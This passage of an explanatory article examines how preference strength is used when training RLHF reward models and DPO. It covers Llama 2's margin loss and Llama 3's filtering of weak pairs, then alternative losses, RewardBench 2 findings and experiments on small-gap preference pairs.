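| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

Without a margin, the weight would be 0.27 in every row. A margin of 3 gives the same weight as having no margin and scoring the chosen response 2 points below the rejected one.

Pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" have a margin of 0, so they train the reward model exactly as they would under a loss with no margin term. They lose influence only relative to the other pairs.

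Touvron and colleagues compared the three versions on the helpfulness test set (accuracy in percent):

| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The large margin raises accuracy by 1.6 points on the strongest pairs and lowers it by 0.2 points on the weakest. Meta's researchers concluded that a larger margin helps on separable pairs and hurts on similar ones, but the evidence that it hurts is a 0.7-point drop from the small margin to the large, with only one figure for each version. Overall accuracy rises by about half a point. Without a margin, accuracy still falls from 79.1% on the strongest pairs to 54.5% on the weakest, so the margin loss did not create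 the pattern in Meta's main results.

As a side effect, the margin pushed scores on the test set towards two extremes, and the large margin did so more strongly. To see how this can happen, suppose seven out of ten annotators call the first response significantly better, and the other three call the second significantly better. Under the plain loss, the best-fitting lead is 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability of preferring the first response under the Bradley-Terry formula. The best-fitting lead rises to 1.43 with the small margin and 3.29 with the large one, and a lead of 3.29 would correspond to 96% under the same formula. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, so the exaggeration does not show up in its accuracy.

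Rejection sampling needs only the ranking of responses, but proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the reward scores themselves. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to shifts in the distribution of these scores and recommended more work on calibration. Meta normalised the scores for PPO, but rescaling cannot undo a split of the scores into two clusters.

### What changed in Llama 3

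*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta removed the margin because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Lambert repeats this explanation in the RLHF Book and adds that using the size of a preference has improved some models but has not become standard practice. In his example, two responses rated 5 and 2 have a margin of 3. Llama 2's annotators instead rated the difference directly, in words, so Meta had to choose a margin for each level.

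The other change, which probably mattered more, was to train only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". Llama 3's annotators still used four levels, the lowest being "marginally better". Meta applied this filter to both the reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on preference pairs without using a reward model's scores.

The Llama 3 paper introduces the filter with the words "Following Llama 2", but the Llama 2 paper describes no such filter and assigns margins to the two preference levels that the filter removes. Those margins would have had no purpose if Meta had already removed pairs at those levels.

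Such a filter would have removed much of Llama 2's data. Given the accuracy at each level and the overall averages, the bottom two levels must make up at least a third of Meta's helpfulness test pairs and more than half of its safety test pairs. Filtering also limits the effect of a margin, which could then only separate "significantly better" from "better". Llama 3 therefore provides weak evidence about whether a margin helps when the weak pairs are kept.

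Meta also tried to collect more informative comparisons. It made the prompts harder as Llama 3 improved and encouraged annotators to edit the response they had chosen. For some prompts this produced three ranked responses, with the edited one ranked highest. An edited response differs from the original in a way the annotator thought worthwhile, while a forced choice between two similar answers may not reflect any such difference.

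### Other ways to use preference strength

As long as a pair stays in training, both the plain loss and the margin loss keep raising the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The effect weakens as the preferred response's lead grows, but it never reaches zero. This makes little sense for a pair the annotator considered almost equal, and several methods change it.

One is to soften the label. The developer assumes a probability ε that the label points the wrong way, and trains on

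loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(lead) − ε log σ(−lead)

This loss is lowest at a lead of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.94 when ε is 0.05 and 0.41 when ε is 0.4. If the lead is larger than that, training reduces it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* used its ten reward models to decide which labels to soften and which to reverse. This method avoids the cost of more annotation, but any mistake that the ten models share would go into the corrected labels.

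*HelpSteer2-Preference* instead multiplied the plain loss by the strength of the preference, so a pair rated 3 counts three times as much as a pair rated 1. This gives strong preferences more influence without the distortion that a margin introduces. If seven annotators strongly prefer one response and three strongly prefer the other, the multiplier applies equally to both sides, and the best-fitting lead stays at 0.85.

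An ordinal loss uses the whole rating scale. It divides the possible score differences into bands, one for each rating, and trains the reward model to put each pair in the right band. If "slightly better" covers score differences from 0 to 1, the ideal difference for such a pair is 0.5, and a difference of 3 counts as an error even though the ranking is correct. The model therefore learns from a weak rating that the two scores should be close. Afsharrad and colleagues tested a model of this kind, with learned cut-offs between the bands. It predicted ratings better than a margin model did, but better rating predictions don't necessarily mean a better chat model.

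All of these methods except label softening rely on annotators meaning the same thing by each rating. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) avoids human ratings by setting the margin from the reward model's own confidence, although overconfidence would make the margins too large. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, and the model currently scores C 0.8 above D, training uses 0.8 as the margin for A over B. The two pairs can come from different prompts, and nobody has to decide how many points "slightly better" is worth.

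### Whether close comparisons matter for the chat model

Touvron and colleagues wrote that accuracy on more distinct responses "matters the most" for improving Llama 2-Chat. They gave no experiment to support this, but it makes sense because mistaking a dangerous or false answer for a good one does more harm than picking the second best of two good answers.

One argument for keeping weak preferences is that the trained reward model often has to compare similar responses. In rejection sampling, it compares responses from the same chat model to the same prompt. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses and kept the one with the highest score. If quality is normally distributed, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the best of 30 beats the second best by an average of only 0.43.

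If a reward model could only separate above-average responses from the rest, picking at random among the above-average ones would improve on an unselected response by about 0.8 standard deviations. Picking the best of 30 responses with a perfect reward model would improve on it by 2.04 standard deviations. So more than half of the possible improvement depends on comparing above-average responses with each other, though not all of those comparisons are close.

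Developers can make the samples more varied by raising the sampling temperature. Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature for sampling 10 to 100 responses from the RLHF-tuned model was 1.2 to 1.3. As they drew more samples, the top score kept rising while the median stayed flat, and they took the gap between the two as the potential gain from rejection sampling. But the scores came from the reward model, so part of the rise may come from responses that it overrated.

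The evidence on whether more accurate reward models produce better results differs by how the developer uses them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on prompts with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25%. (A subset with several correct responses per prompt had its own scoring.) The researchers then used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses on seven outside benchmarks. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

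The researchers also used 17 reward models for PPO. The chat model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that a comparable model reached with DPO. Some top-scoring reward models did much worse because they had a different starting point from the chat model or had learned from different prompts. For example, a reward model built from Llama Instruct was a poor match for a Tulu chat model, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Malik and colleagues concluded that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

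The plateau in PPO partly supports Meta's claim, since a reward model that gets the clear cases right may already provide most of what PPO can use. The best-of-16 results suggest instead that further gains in accuracy keep helping. Neither result is conclusive, because RewardBench 2 mostly compares correct answers with incorrect ones and does not sort pairs by how strongly people preferred one.

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 addresses weak preferences more directly. It has 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and does better if its scores for the correct answers are close together. When two responses are equally good, this is a more sensible target than matching an annotator's forced choice. Ties scores correlated less strongly with the outside benchmarks, which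 Malik and colleagues attribute to those benchmarks not testing the skill directly.

Later work found a weaker link between accuracy and training results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a policy gradient method (the family of algorithms that includes PPO). The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the language model was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. The main experiments used another reward model in place of human judgement, but the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the responses.

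They argue that the harm from a ranking error depends on how the responses compare with the chat model's current output. If the reward model ranks the worse of two responses higher but scores both below the chat model's average, training generally moves the chat model away from both, so the error does little harm. This can be true even when people see a large difference between the two responses.

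Scoring a fairly good response too low can even help training. In a simplified simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, training on the true rewards concentrated on it and stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, training went straight to the best one. Exaggerating the small difference between the two sped up learning. So a close comparison can have a large effect on training, but the reward model that orders and spaces responses most accurately is not necessarily the best one to train with.

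The researchers also tried an accuracy measure that ignores errors in which every rejected response scores below the chat model's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but still not well.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training also depends on the test pairs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting model. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural knowledge, explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy predicted the results of RLHF poorly, but a score that also checked the reasoning predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.947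 on HelpSteer3. Checking the reasoning could be especially useful on close pairs, where a guess is right half the time.

### Experiments with small-gap pairs

Other researchers have trained chat models directly on pairs with small quality gaps, mostly with DPO. DPO applies the ranking loss to an implicit score,

r = β log(π(response) / π_ref(response))

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model (usually the starting model), and β is a constant. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It can do this while lowering both, a problem known as likelihood displacement, and similar responses seem especially prone to it. Meta added a term to Llama 3's DPO loss that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely.

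In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by language models. They sorted pairs of responses into three groups by the gap between their ratings, then trained Llama 3 8B separately on 5,000 pairs from each group. Results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, got worse as the gap shrank. This supports filtering out pairs with small gaps, at least when training with DPO.

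MixDPO applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest, and then fine-tunes the model on only the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.42%, compared with 9.37% for ordinary DPO. Dropping the small-gap pairs gave a lower length-adjusted win rate than fine-tuning on them.

The result is less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared when Pang and colleagues treated more pairs as close. The adjusted score fell to 6.48% with 18,653 such pairs and to 3.80% with 30,653.

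For close pairs, the successful version of MixDPO treats the chosen response as a good example and ignores the rejected one. If both responses are good, the method works about as well when the label is random. The experiment therefore shows that close pairs can contain useful text, but not that their preference labels are reliable.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) separately varies the quality of the chosen response and the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Among the small-gap datasets, the one with better chosen responses produced the better model. A filter based only on the gap would not distinguish a pair of excellent answers from a pair of poor ones.

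*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps instead of filtering them out, on the grounds that they produce stronger gradients and carry more information. But it measures the gap in DPO's implicit scores, where a small gap means that the model has not yet learned to separate the responses. A person might still find the difference obvious. DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.5 when the implicit scores are equal and 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, regardless of the annotator's rating. As *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out, when training starts from the reference model, every pair begins with an implicit gap of zero and therefore the same weight.

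The size of a rated gap also depends on the rater. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that strong reward models can reliably rank responses of similar quality and so produce datasets with small gaps, while weaker ones detect only obvious differences. So a small gap from a strong reward model may be more trustworthy than a "negligibly better / unsure" rating from a person who had to pick one response.

The effect of a filter is also hard to isolate, because filtering changes the amount and mix of the data as well as the size of the gaps. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* tested minimum rating differences from one to five points, and the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815 as the minimum rose. The share of pairs in which the chosen response came from a stronger teacher model rose from about 30% at the two lowest settings to between 35% and 38% at the others. The experiment did not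 include training on unfiltered data, but the paper cites earlier work by Rosset and colleagues (2024) that found filtering did better than training on every pair. Pang and colleagues cite a study with the opposite result, in which removing difficult pairs made DPO worse on tests of trustworthiness.
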